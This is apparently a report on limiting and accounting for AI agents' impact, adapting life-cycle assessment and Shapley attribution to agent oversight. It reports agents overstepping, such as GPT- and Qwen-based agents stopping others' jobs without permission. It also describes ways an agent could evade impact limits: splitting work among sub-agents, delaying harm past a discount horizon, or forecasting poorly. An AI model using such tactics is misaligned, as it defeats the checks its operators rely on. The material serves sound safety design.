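In 10,000 simulated schedules of up to 22 jobs, the shortcut's charges differed from exact Shapley values by 19% on average, while charges based only on use differed by 80%. For the worst-treated job in each schedule, the average differences were 55% and 279%. The shortcut can overcharge jobs that run for a very long time, which could include an agent that a company never switches off. It also works with forecasts of demand. In a nine-day test, forecast rates were off by 2.3% on average and 15.7% at worst, so an agent could know its approximate charge before it started. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) reports a faster approximation that divides an electricity grid's emissions among thousands of participants within five minutes.

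### Harm that takes two agents

The same arithmetic applies to damage. Suppose the pricing agent is tidying the supplier records and deletes the field that holds the maximum order for soap. The reconciliation agent then misreads a quantity and orders 100 crates too many. The mail tool would have rejected the order if the maximum had still been in place, so the extra crates arrive only because both agents made a mistake.

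Counting the damage each agent would have caused alone gives 0 crates for both, so neither exceeds any limit. Counting the damage each agent's absence would have prevented gives 100 crates for both, and the total of 200 is twice the actual damage. The Shapley value averages the damage each agent adds over both orders of arrival. Whichever agent comes first adds 0 and the other adds 100, so each has a share of 50.

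Counting by absence is just as awkward in the opposite case, where both agents delete the same customer's account and either deletion would have been enough. It gives each agent 0, because the other would have deleted the account anyway. The Shapley value again splits the damage equally.

Suppose the retailer adds a third agent that must approve every order, and it approves the order for 100 crates. The order needed all three agents, so each share falls to 33, even though the first two agents acted as before and the same 100 crates arrive. With *n* necessary agents, each share is 100/*n*, so five agents would be enough to bring everyone within a limit of 20 crates. An agent could lower the shares in this way without any bad intent, by having one sub-agent draft orders and another send them.

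Adding the sub-agents' shares to their parent's fixes only part of this. If the reconciliation agent has one sub-agent send the order, the two together are responsible for 67 crates, but the pricing agent's share still drops from 50 to 33. The retailer should instead settle the list of participants before the run and count each agent and all its sub-agents as one participant. The shares then stay at 50 however the reconciliation agent organises its work. But if the approving agent is independent, it counts as a third participant and still reduces the other agents' shares.

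Shapley shares are reasonable for dividing a bill or deciding which agent to repair first. They are much less useful when the gateway has to decide whether to stop the order. A share of 50 crates is irrelevant to that decision, because refusing the order would prevent all 100.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Two late-2026 studies of language-model agents suggest that joint failures of this kind are common. Both compared groups of agents with a single agent doing the same work, though neither set numerical limits on impact.

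Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between saving money and saving lives.

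A team of one manager and eight programmers made much worse choices than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program, missing roughly 16 more patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, therefore didn't predict how a team would do on another task.

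The programmers mostly did the jobs they had been given, but nobody had the job of checking the whole program, and that check was missed. Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team did. That advantage shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The AI model that read the transcripts for these behaviours had access to each program's final score, which may have biased its assessment, and the explanation fitted the news task less well. But the explanation is consistent with the results of their attempted fixes. Having a reviewer approve each programmer's part did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewer was told to look for safety problems.

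That counts against limits on single agents, which also check one part at a time. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety was unreliable too, which is weak evidence against charging the full 100 crates to each agent in the hope that all of them will be careful. The most effective approach combined a written safety specification with one programmer who had the authority to change anyone's code, but it still left the news recommender 8 points short with Opus 4.6.

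*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents drew on one overnight token allowance that was too small for everyone's jobs. A single agent acting for all the researchers, using Claude Opus 5, achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

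The shared allowance limited how much the agents could use, but didn't prevent waste. Larger teams put more of their tokens into jobs that never finished, and many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, between four and seven times a night. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight outperform the single agent.

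A lead agent didn't help in another setting, where agents filled a shared shopping cart or booking and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but it often paid before the message arrived. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with Opus 5. When only a lead agent could pay, the request was kept in 47% of reruns, against 46% with no change. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised that share to 73%.

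### One limit for the whole group

Limits on individual agents can bound a group's token use, because the group's total is the sum of what each agent uses. Damage may not add up this way, as the soap order showed, so a group can do more damage than the individual limits would suggest. A limit on the group avoids this problem because it counts all the crates that arrive, without assigning them to individual agents.

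| What the limit counts | Two necessary agents | Three necessary agents |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent would cause alone | 0 each | 0 each |
| What each one's absence would prevent | 100 each | 100 each |
| Each agent's Shapley value | 50 each | 33 each |
| What the group causes | 100 in total | 100 in total |

The retailer can enforce a group limit with the copied records it already uses for testing. But if the two agents test their changes at the same time on separate copies, neither test shows any damage and both changes go through. The gateway should therefore accept one change at a time and test it on records that include every earlier change. The deletion of the maximum would then pass, but the order would fail because its test would show 100 unwanted crates.

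Such a check always stops the last agent to act, even if an earlier one made the worse mistake. This is an unfair way to assign blame, but it keeps the lorry away. The retailer can calculate the Shapley shares afterwards, which would mean testing eight combinations on its copy for three agents and 1,024 for ten.

One agent can also easily exhaust a shared limit. If the delivery agent causes 480 of the 500 unwanted crates allowed for the week on Monday, the others may have to stop work over small errors. Giving each agent a smaller limit within the group's limit prevents this. The retailer also needs to name one person or agent to watch the total, with the power to halt any of the others. Otherwise each agent may treat watching the total as somebody else's job, as the programmers did.

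None of this works if the retailer doesn't control the group. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a game in which similar agents chose between two roads after receiving the same forecast about the others. The agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any one agent could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that testers should examine whole populations of agents and report who ends up worse off.

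If several shops' agents all read the same forecast of a soap shortage, their orders could use up a wholesaler's stock even if each order is within its own shop's limit. No shop can cap the others' orders, but the wholesaler can because it sees all of them before it ships anything.

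## Where to stop counting: truncation error upstream and downstream

The wholesaler can see every shop's orders, but not what happens after the lorries leave or where the soap's ingredients came from. Any accountant faces the same limits. The agent's $40 of purchases depends on a chain of suppliers, and each order starts a chain of effects, neither of which has a natural end. Life-cycle assessors usually either leave out inputs that look small or use a calculation that covers the whole supply chain at once.

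### Leaving out the small inputs

A cut-off rule sets the size below which an assessor may ignore an input, such as 1% of the product's mass. *Cut-off criteria* (Inaba, 2026) lists mass, energy and environmental significance as the usual grounds for a cut-off.

These rules are circular because an omission is small only in relation to the total, which the assessor can't know without measuring what they left out. Suh (2004), in *Materials and energy flows in industry and ecosystem networks*, points out that assessors have to show that a process is negligible when they have often never assessed it. ISO's procedure starts with a provisional boundary and widens it when sensitivity tests show that another process matters, but a sensitivity test needs at least a rough figure for that process.

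Mass and energy are easier to check, but Suh gives three reasons not to rely on them. A light input can do a lot of harm. Inputs such as insurance or accounting add no mass to the product. Small omissions also add up. If 40 of a shirt's inputs each caused 0.9% of its emissions, a 1% rule would leave out 36% of the total. Some researchers added price as a third criterion, but Suh reports that this doesn't guarantee a sufficiently complete account either.

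A cut-off based on tokens would be a particularly bad rule for an agent, because the mistaken order for 400 crates uses only about 0.02% of the retailer's 2 million tokens. A cut-off based on crates is better, but small omissions can still add up. If the retailer ignored every effect smaller than one crate, the agent could cause 0.9 unwanted crates at each of 300 suppliers, or 270 crates in total, which is over half the weekly ceiling of 500.

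A limit on the sum of all omissions would prevent this, and Inaba notes that some guidelines stress cumulative contributions. Inaba also thinks cut-offs matter less than they used to, because databases now offer stand-in figures for inputs that assessors once had to leave out. However, the databases also have gaps.

### Adding up the whole supply chain

With input-output analysis, analysts don't have to choose which suppliers to follow, because it uses tables that record how much each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief published the first large input-output study in 1936, and most countries now publish these tables.

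Let *A* be a square table with a row and a column for each industry. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the value of industry *i*'s products needed to make $1 of industry *j*'s products. Let *y* be the list of what final customers buy. To supply *y*, companies have to buy *Ay* from their own suppliers, who in turn buy *A*²*y* from theirs, and so on. Total production is therefore

*x* = *y* + *Ay* + *A*²*y* + *A*³*y* + …

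Multiplying both sides by *A* gives the same series without its first term:

*Ax* = *Ay* + *A*²*y* + *A*³*y* + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *x* − *Ax* = *y*, so

*x* = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup>*y*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged when it multiplies it. The accountant then multiplies each industry's production by its emissions per dollar to get the footprint.

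The subtraction works only if the series has a finite total. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez (2025), in *Critical Analysis of the Path-Exchange Method for Hybrid Life-Cycle Assessment*, give the condition that no entry of *A* is negative and each column adds up to less than 1. This means a dollar's worth of output needs less than a dollar's worth of inputs, and the rest of the dollar pays for wages, taxes and profit. If no industry spends more than 70 cents of each dollar on inputs, each layer of purchases is at most 70% of the one before, so the layers shrink towards zero.

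Suppose an economy has only two industries. Making a dollar's worth of steel takes 20 cents of steel and 30 cents of electricity, and making a dollar's worth of electricity takes 10 cents of steel and 20 cents of electricity. A customer buys $100 of steel.

| Layer | Steel ($) | Electricity ($) | Both ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the customer's purchase | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| 1: inputs to that steel | 20.00 | 30.00 | 50.00 |
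| 2: inputs to those inputs | 7.00 | 12.00 | 19.00 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 4.50 | 7.10 |
| All layers, from the formula | 131.15 | 49.18 | 180.33 |

Steel and electricity are each used to produce the other, but the total stays finite because each pass around this loop adds less than the last. Layer 3 is about 37% of layer 2, and later layers keep shrinking by nearly the same ratio. This ratio is *λ*, the dominant eigenvalue of *A*. The closer *λ* is to 1, the larger the share of the total that lies far up the supply chain.

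The eigenvalue also offers a partial way out of the circularity. Once the layers are shrinking steadily, an accountant who stops can estimate the missing part as

remainder ≈ last layer counted × *λ* / (1 − *λ*).

Stopping after layer 2 gives a remainder of about $11.30, which agrees with the table. The accountant needs a reasonable estimate of *λ*, but not the true total.

### What 10,000 input chains miss

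Lenzen's *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI* uses Australian input-output data to test how much of the total energy use a very detailed study would find. The first layer of inputs required evaluating about 100 suppliers, and the second about 10,000 input chains. Even then, the account missed 20% to 50% of the energy. Electricity generation was an exception, where the first 100 suppliers were enough because most of the energy use is close to the power station.

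These differences can make comparisons misleading. If two assessors trace a plastic bottle and a glass bottle back through the same number of supply-chain layers, they may still count a larger share of one bottle's burden than of the other's. One bottle might have the lower total only because more of its burden lies further up the chain, beyond the layers counted.

Input-output tables have errors of their own. They record money rather than physical quantities, so Lenzen's basic method assumes that $100 of electricity contains as much energy when an aluminium smelter buys it as when a travel agency does, although the smelter probably pays less per unit. They also combine different products, such as navy vessels and aluminium dinghies in Australia's ship and boat industry. Lenzen found errors of 20% to 80% in most individual entries of the table, but only about 10% to 20% in the final energy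 figures, because random errors partly cancel when many entries are added. Truncation errors can't cancel, since every omitted supplier makes the total too low. An earlier article, *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories* (Lenzen, 2000), concluded that the uncertainty of input-output results is often smaller than the truncation error of even a third-layer study.

### Hybrid assessment and the popcorn dispute

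Hybrid assessment combines the two methods by studying the main processes in detail and using industry averages to fill the gaps. Agez, Wood and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car in *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases*. A study based on parts lists may cover the steel well but omit lubricants, computers and business services. The assessor can take those from the figures for the average vehicle, but must first remove the steel from those figures to avoid counting it twice.

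Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, showed that filling a gap can make an account less accurate. They invented an economy with five products (corn, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn) to calculate the true emissions of a kilogram of popcorn, and then treated the data on corn as missing.

| Method | Carbon dioxide per kg of popcorn (kg) | Error |
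|---|---|---|
| Complete account | 3.55 | None |
| Detailed account without corn | 2.36 | 34% too low |
| Input-output account with corn and wheat merged | 5.84 | 64% too high |
| Hybrid account, with the merged figure in place of corn | 5.87 | 65% too high |

The hybrid account did badly because wheat emits five times as much as corn per dollar, and the merged "agriculture" industry's emissions per dollar fell between the two. When Yang and colleagues made wheat's emissions similar to corn's, the hybrid account became the more accurate one.

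Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, replied that the popcorn economy was unrealistic because its industries bought so little from each other (its dominant eigenvalue was 0.12). When they added stronger links, such as running the energy system largely on corn-based fuel, the eigenvalue rose to 0.67. Dropping the third and higher orders of inputs then caused an error of about 41%, compared with less than 1% in the original economy.

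Their best evidence comes from real economies. The eigenvalues they list range from 0.39 for Rwanda to 0.82 for Italy, with China at 0.67, the UK at 0.70 and the United States at 0.71. Even Rwanda's eigenvalue is three times that of the popcorn economy. A small bicycle supply chain they built from a standard LCA database had an eigenvalue of 0.72.

Their altered popcorn economy is less convincing. At the prices they took from Yang and colleagues, a kilogram of corn sells for $2 but needs $2.90 of energy and machinery, so farmers would lose money growing it. They also report that leaving out corn now causes an error of 70.8%, slightly more than the 70.0% from merging corn with wheat. But the totals in their accepted manuscript are 8.78 kg for the complete account, 2.35 kg without corn and 15.93 kg with the merged industry. These totals imply errors of 73% and 81%, which would leave merging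 as the larger error.

Pomponi and Lenzen are right that real supply chains converge slowly, but Yang and colleagues' warning about averages still holds. Pomponi and Lenzen agree that assessors shouldn't merge very dissimilar industries. When they changed the emissions per dollar of corn and wheat in the original economy from 1 and 5 kg to 2 and 4 kg, the merging error fell from 64% to 25%. Real tables usually have 50 to 500 industries per country, and an Australian project split 106 industries into 1,284. An assessor missing data on electricity can usually rely on the industry average, as Yang and colleagues say, but one missing data on cabbage may do better to leave the gap and report it.

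### Nine layers for 95%

A model with only one number shows how much the eigenvalue matters. Suppose each layer is exactly *λ* times the one before. The first *n* layers, including the product's own emissions, then make up a share of the total equal to

1 − *λ<sup>n</sup>*.

| Economy with a similar eigenvalue | *λ* | Share in the first three layers | Layers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original popcorn example | 0.12 | 99.8% | 2 |
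| Rwanda | 0.39 | 94% | 4 |
| UK or United States | 0.70 | 66% | 9 |
| Italy | 0.82 | 45% | 16 |

At 0.70, three layers cover 66% of the total, which is within Lenzen's range of 50% to 80%. If every company had 100 suppliers, the ninth layer would contain 10<sup>16</sup> separate chains, too many to investigate one by one. The formula (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> includes them all without listing them, so Weinold and Majeau-Bettez recommend calculating hybrid accounts with matrices rather than tracing individual paths.

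The model is only a rough guide because early layers don't shrink at a constant rate. For an eigenvalue of 0.67, it predicts that counting only the first three layers omits 30% of the total, but Pomponi and Lenzen found 41% for popcorn.

### Why estimates of the missing part differ

Measuring a truncation error requires a complete account to compare with, and none exists for any real product. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, point out that most estimates use an artificial benchmark instead. They applied several methods to the same input-output data and found that the choice of method could change the estimated error significantly. In an earlier conference paper, *Many a mickle makes a muckle*, Ward and colleagues found that for the United States, leaving out particular industries caused errors of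 up to 20%, and changing the cut-off rule could raise existing estimates by 10 percentage points on average.

Ward and colleagues also found that stricter cut-offs had little effect on the error. This makes sense if the missing part consists of entire categories that the assessor never listed, such as services. A stricter mass threshold wouldn't add an insurance policy, for example, because it has no mass. Pomponi and Lenzen cite a finding that services directly cause 5% of US emissions but account for 38% of the life-cycle emissions of what Americans buy.

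In a 2020 paper, Agez and colleagues tried to correct all of ecoinvent, a large database of industrial processes, rather than single products. They used software to fill its gaps with averages from a table of the world economy. The estimated climate impact of the corrected processes rose by a median of 7% and a mean of 14%, and a few rose more than tenfold. These figures are much lower than Lenzen's, partly because the database already covers long supply chains and partly because the software added only what it could identify as missing.

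A second paper, *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation* (Agez, Muller and colleagues, 2022), added machinery and buildings. National accounts usually treat these as final purchases, so *A* leaves out the factory that made a product. A second table, *K*, corrects this by assigning each industry the equipment it uses up in a year, and the formula becomes (*I* − (*A* + *K*))<sup>−1</sup>. With this and two other corrections, the impacts of individual processes rose by between a few percent and threefold.

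AI depends heavily on equipment such as chips and data centres, but *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that published carbon assessments of AI rarely quantify emissions from hardware manufacturing and the rest of the cloud supply chain. Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues (2026), in *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?*, point out that a complete inventory is impossible for a computer, as it is for a T-shirt. Assessors therefore estimate impacts from features such as circuit board area, and these estimates are hard to check because nobody can easily repeat the manufacturing.

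Corlay and colleagues also doubt that researchers are careful enough when they combine such estimates. They want every figure to come with a record of the model that produced it and the range of products for which it is valid. For a budget, this record is more useful than counting one more layer of suppliers, because two accountants who disagree can at least use it to find out why.

The retailer can use its spending to set a rough upper limit on the emissions from its purchases. If no company in the chain spends more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales on inputs, $40 of purchases can lead to at most 40 / (1 − 0.7), or about $133, of sales along the whole chain. Multiplying $133 by the highest emissions per dollar of any industry in the chain gives the most emissions the purchases could cause. This limit will usually be far too high, but unlike a truncated account, it can't be too low if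 the 70 cents and the emissions figure are right. The method fails for a free service, or for an AI company that sells tokens for less than they cost to produce.

### The same sum, looking forward

Nearly the same formula can give the sum of an agent's later effects. This comparison is the report's inference from the algebra, not a published finding.

Imagine that the world can be in any of a number of states, and let *P* be a table of probabilities. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the chance that a world in state *i* now will be in state *j* one step later. Let *r* list the harm that occurs during one step in each state. The expected harm is *r* in the first step, *Pr* in the second, *P*²*r* in the third and so on. Designers of learning agents usually multiply each later step by another factor of *γ*, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The total is then

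*r* + *γPr* + *γ*²*P*²*r* + … = (*I* − *γP*)<sup>−1</sup>*r*.

This is the supply-chain formula with *γP* in place of *A*, but it converges for a different reason. The supply-chain series converges because the columns of *A* add up to less than 1, since companies pay wages as well as suppliers. Each row of *P* adds up to exactly 1 because it contains the probabilities of every possible next state, so later terms shrink only because the designer chose a *γ* below 1.

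| | Supply chain | Agent's effects |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer contains | Purchases by the layer before | Expected harm one step later |
| Layers shrink because | Inputs cost less than the output | The designer chose a discount |
| 95% of the total lies within | 9 layers at *λ* = 0.7 | About 300 steps at *γ* = 0.99, if harm per step is constant |
| The part left out is | A real burden that nobody counted | Mostly harm that the designer decided to ignore |

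*γ* therefore acts as a gradual system boundary. The next table shows how far the boundary moves when *γ* changes slightly. The last column uses the 360 extra crates from the wrong pack size.

| *γ* | Steps that carry 95% of the weight | Weight of harm 1,000 steps away | 360 crates, 1,000 steps away, count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 0.00004 | 0.016 crates |
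| 0.999 | 2,995 | 0.37 | 132 crates |

With *γ* at 0.99, the agent could bring the 360 crates under its limit of 20 by delaying them for 288 steps. This is leakage through time instead of across a company's boundary. The result also depends on how long a step lasts, so two accountants who both use 0.99 can disagree if their steps differ in length. A delay of 288 steps is less than five hours if each step is a minute and more than nine months if each step is a day.

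The impact measures tested in gridworlds contain the same discount. Naiff and Goel define the reachability of a state as the average of *γ<sup>N</sup>*, where *N* is the number of steps needed to get there. At *γ* = 0.99, a state 1,000 steps away has a reachability of only 0.00004, so an agent that makes it unreachable loses almost no reachability. The values in AUP usually include a discount too. This caused no problem on a small board where every square was a few moves away, but it could hide most of the damage done by an agent that edits records today and affects deliveries next month.

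Life-cycle assessors make a comparable choice when they measure methane's warming over 20 years or 100. But they choose from a few standard periods, and methane, unlike an agent, can't delay its effects until after the period ends.

### Effects that fade, last or grow

Sometimes a discount describes something real. Suppose a wrong pack size in the records adds 10 crates a week until someone notices, and the retailer's staff find a quarter of the remaining errors of this kind each week. The chance that an error survives another week is 0.75, so the expected total is

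10 + 7.5 + 5.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.75) = 40 crates.

A four-week test would find 27 of these on average. The retailer can estimate the other 13 from the rate at which the effect fades, just as an assessor can estimate the suppliers beyond the last layer. It could measure that rate by planting harmless errors in its records and timing how long they last. Here the 0.75 describes the staff, and the edit would fail the 20-crate limit without anyone having to decide how much weight to give future effects.

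Other effects last indefinitely. If the agent deletes the only record of a supplier's allergy warnings, the loss is as large in ten years as it is this week. Adding up the loss week by week without a discount gives an infinite total. A weekly discount factor *γ* of 0.99 gives a total of exactly 100 weeks' loss, but only because the designer chose that *γ*. It is simpler to count the deletion once, as a permanent change, and set a separate limit for such changes.

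Self-copying processes are the hardest to count. Suppose the agent writes a reorder rule that orders 10 unneeded crates a week, and every copy of the rule makes another copy each week. The weekly orders are 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on. The first four weeks total 150 crates, and the fifth adds 160. Because each week adds more than all the previous weeks combined, no stopping point passes the convergence test.

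Discounting doesn't help much, because a discount strong enough to make the total finite gives the least weight to the weeks with the most damage. The total converges only if the weekly *γ* is below 0.5. At 0.4 it comes to 50 crates, but the 1,280 crates ordered in the eighth week count as about 2.

In reality something would stop the growth, such as a full warehouse or an employee who notices the lorries. A designer can model this limit by capping the harm per step, which makes the discounted total finite for any *γ* below 1. But at *γ* = 0.99, a catastrophe that causes the maximum harm in every step would count for 100 steps of that harm if it started immediately, and less than a hundredth of one step if it started 1,000 steps from now.

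The retailer can check an action before approving it by running the copied records forward and comparing each week's number of unwanted crates with the previous week's. If the numbers are falling steadily, it can estimate the rest and compare the total with the limit. If they are level or rising, it can't estimate a total, and the agent has to ask the purchasing manager. This check would catch the self-copying rule in its second week. It would miss a rule that stays inactive throughout the test, so the retailer still needs to search for future start dates.

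This is a better use of LCA's method than choosing a discount factor *γ* and trusting the result. Assessors can estimate the impact of the suppliers they left out because they have evidence that each successive layer of suppliers contributes less. An accountant counting an agent's effects needs the same kind of evidence, which a discount factor doesn't provide.

### The butterfly problem

Tiny causes can also have large effects that nobody could have foreseen. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The movement slightly alters the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a different person is born and changes the course of history. If all such differences counted, every action, including doing nothing, would have an enormous impact, and a limit on impact would be useless.

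This is why they would count only predictable effects. Lifting a finger may determine which storms occur next year, but as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't make storms more likely. The accountant should therefore compare what to expect if the action is taken with what to expect if it isn't, rather than compare one possible future with another.

The agent's measured impact depends on whether the retailer averages the simulations before or after comparing them. Suppose the shop's weekly soap order is either 30 or 50 crates, with equal chances, depending on sales, and the agent takes an action unrelated to soap. If the retailer runs one simulation with the action and a separate one without it, the orders will differ by 20 crates half the time, so the agent will appear to change the order by 10 crates on average. If the retailer averages many runs of each kind first, both averages will be about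 40 and the difference will be close to 0. One of Naiff and Goel's illustrative formulas averages the sizes of the differences between individual runs, so it would attribute this random variation to the agent.

Averages can also miss a gamble, since an action that is equally likely to add or remove 300 crates has an average change of 0. Naiff and Goel describe an alternative that compares the probability of each event with and without the action. It would detect the gamble, because the action makes an extra 300 crates much more likely, but would still ignore the finger.

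Whether an effect is predictable depends on who is predicting it. The stricter the test, the more an agent gains from a poor forecast, and a weak agent would have a larger allowance than a capable one for the same action. One proposal that Naiff and Goel review has the agent estimate what a much better forecaster would expect. The agent then has less to gain from forecasting poorly, but it still produces the estimate. Using the retailer's own simulation avoids this problem. If the retailer improves the simulation next year, some actions that once counted as harmless will exceed the limit, so the retailer has to record which version it used, much as Corlay and colleagues ask for LCA models.

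Predictability doesn't settle which effects matter, either. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI calculates that its work has put the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. The effect is predictable and involves so much mass that, measured by mass, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. Discounting later effects would remove the orbital shift from the account, but it would also remove any disaster the agent had postponed. Counting effects on things people care about, such as crates, records or lives, would exclude the orbital shift and keep the postponed disaster.

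## Setting the limit and checking the account

Once the retailer has drawn its boundaries, it can set each limit by using trial runs to see how much a normal task needs and asking the owner how much loss is tolerable. Suppose 20 trial reconciliations use between 0.9 and 1.6 million tokens. A limit of 2 million leaves room for a difficult week, and at $5 per million tokens, a run that goes wrong wastes at most $10. If the owner would accept a loss of only $4, the limit would be 800,000 tokens, which is less than any of the trials used, and the retailer would need a cheaper agent or a smaller task.

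The count of unwanted crates covers only those the task doesn't require, so the limit depends on how many the shop can tolerate. If the storeroom has space for 40 surplus crates from any one supplier in a week, the limit has to be lower than 40, because the count will miss some of them.

### A margin for what the count misses

Lenzen's very detailed energy accounts captured 50% to 80% of the true total. If an agent's account is equally complete and totals 60, the true total is between 60/0.8 = 75 and 60/0.5 = 120, so an owner who set a limit of 100 can't tell whether the agent exceeded it.

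| Count | True total | Against a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 56 to 90 | Within it |
| 60 | 75 to 120 | Unclear |
| 85 | 106 to 170 | Over it |

For any completeness from 50% to 80%, counts up to 50 are safe and counts above 80 mean the limit has been broken. For counts in between, the owner has to decide which mistake would be worse. If every completeness in that range is equally likely, a count of 60 has a one-in-three chance of meaning a total above 100. That risk may be acceptable for spending on searches but not for deleted customer accounts. The agent can also stop and ask a person when its count is in the unclear range.

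Dividing by the completeness doesn't help with effects that the count misses entirely. An email that leads a supplier to set aside 30 crates scores 0 on the copied records, and 0 divided by 0.5 is still 0. The owner can subtract an allowance for such effects first:

highest permitted count = lowest completeness × (tolerable total − allowance for uncounted effects).

With a tolerable total of 100, a completeness of at least 50% and an allowance of 10, the highest permitted count is 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 45. The retailer's fixed order form rules out free-form emails and automatic rules, so the retailer could set its allowance at 0. If its past counts included at least half of the surplus crates that later arrived, its limit is 0.5 × 40 = 20 crates. The retailer should repeat that comparison after the limit takes effect, because an agent that has to keep a count low may start to rely on the routes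 that the count covers worst.

### A cap or a price

Most of the impact measures that researchers have tested, including AUP, are penalties rather than caps, so the agent can exceed any level of impact if the reward is large enough. The price of impact depends on the penalty's weight, *λ*. (This *λ* has nothing to do with the eigenvalue of a supply chain.)

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, discusses how to choose the weight, *λ*. If it is too small, the agent still causes side effects, and if it is too large, the agent can't do its job. The weight usually also has to convert units, for example from crates into dollars. The paper points out that each weight implies a cap. In optimisation theory, *λ* is the penalty per unit of impact at which a penalised agent makes the same choice as an agent under a fixed limit.

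Suppose the retailer's agent has three ways to order soap, and the retailer charges it *λ* dollars for each surplus crate.

| Option | Saving | Surplus crates | Score at $7 a crate | Score at $5.50 | Score at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the exact amount | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round up to full pallets | $60 | 10 | −10 | 5 | 20 |
| Take a bulk offer | $260 | 50 | −90 | −15 | 60 |

With a cap of 20 crates, the agent rounds up to full pallets. With a penalty, it does so only if the weight is between $5 and $6. Lindner and colleagues cite an earlier warning that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. A retailer that started at $10 and went down in steps of $3 would miss the useful range, because the agent orders no surplus at $7 and 50 surplus crates at $4.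 Lindner and colleagues describe the same danger, a jump from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

Sometimes no weight can reproduce the choice an agent would make under a cap. If full pallets saved only $40, an agent under a cap would still choose them, but no weight would lead to that choice, because the pallets would beat the exact order only at weights below $4 and the bulk offer only at weights above $5.50. Every cap has a matching weight only if each extra crate saves less than the one before, which is often not the case with bulk discounts.

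A cap gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. Under a cap of 20, the agent would accept 20 surplus crates to save a dollar. The retailer can combine the two methods by keeping the cap and charging $2 for each surplus crate up to it. The agent would still round up to full pallets but would refuse the 20 crates. An error in the charge wouldn't matter much, because the cap would still limit the surplus.

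Neither method can fix a bad measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a little toxic waste, and another a lot of harmless oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction, and changing its weight can only produce a plant that may poison its neighbours or one that doesn't operate. A cap on tonnes of waste would have the same flaw. Lindner and colleagues also suggest that a high penalty should prompt the designer to give the system feedback, which is a good way to handle counts in the unclear range.

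### Adjusting the weight after each mistake

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes a way to set the weight while the agent works. Its penalty works like AUP's, with scoring programs comparing each action with a safe default, and the agent chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus *λ* times the penalty. Someone then records a loss between 0, for no harm, and 1, and the weight changes as follows:

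*λ*(*t* + 1) = *λ*(*t*) + *η*(loss − target).

The target is the average loss the owner will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose both are 0.1. A violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the weight stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

Adding up the changes over *T* steps shows why the method works:

average loss = target + (final weight − starting weight) / (*ηT*).

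The average can stay above the target only if the weight keeps growing. But once the weight reaches some level *λ*<sub>max</sub>, the penalty outweighs any possible gain and the agent always chooses the safe default. The default causes no loss, so the weight starts to fall again. It can pass *λ*<sub>max</sub> by at most one adjustment, which is never larger than *η*. Therefore, provided the weight doesn't start above that level,

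average loss ≤ target + ((*λ*<sub>max</sub> − starting weight)/*η* + 1) / *T*.

If *λ*<sub>max</sub> is 1, the starting weight is 0 and *η* is 0.1, the last term is 11/*T*. With a target of 5%, the average loss is then at most 16% after 100 steps and at most about 6% after 1,000, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

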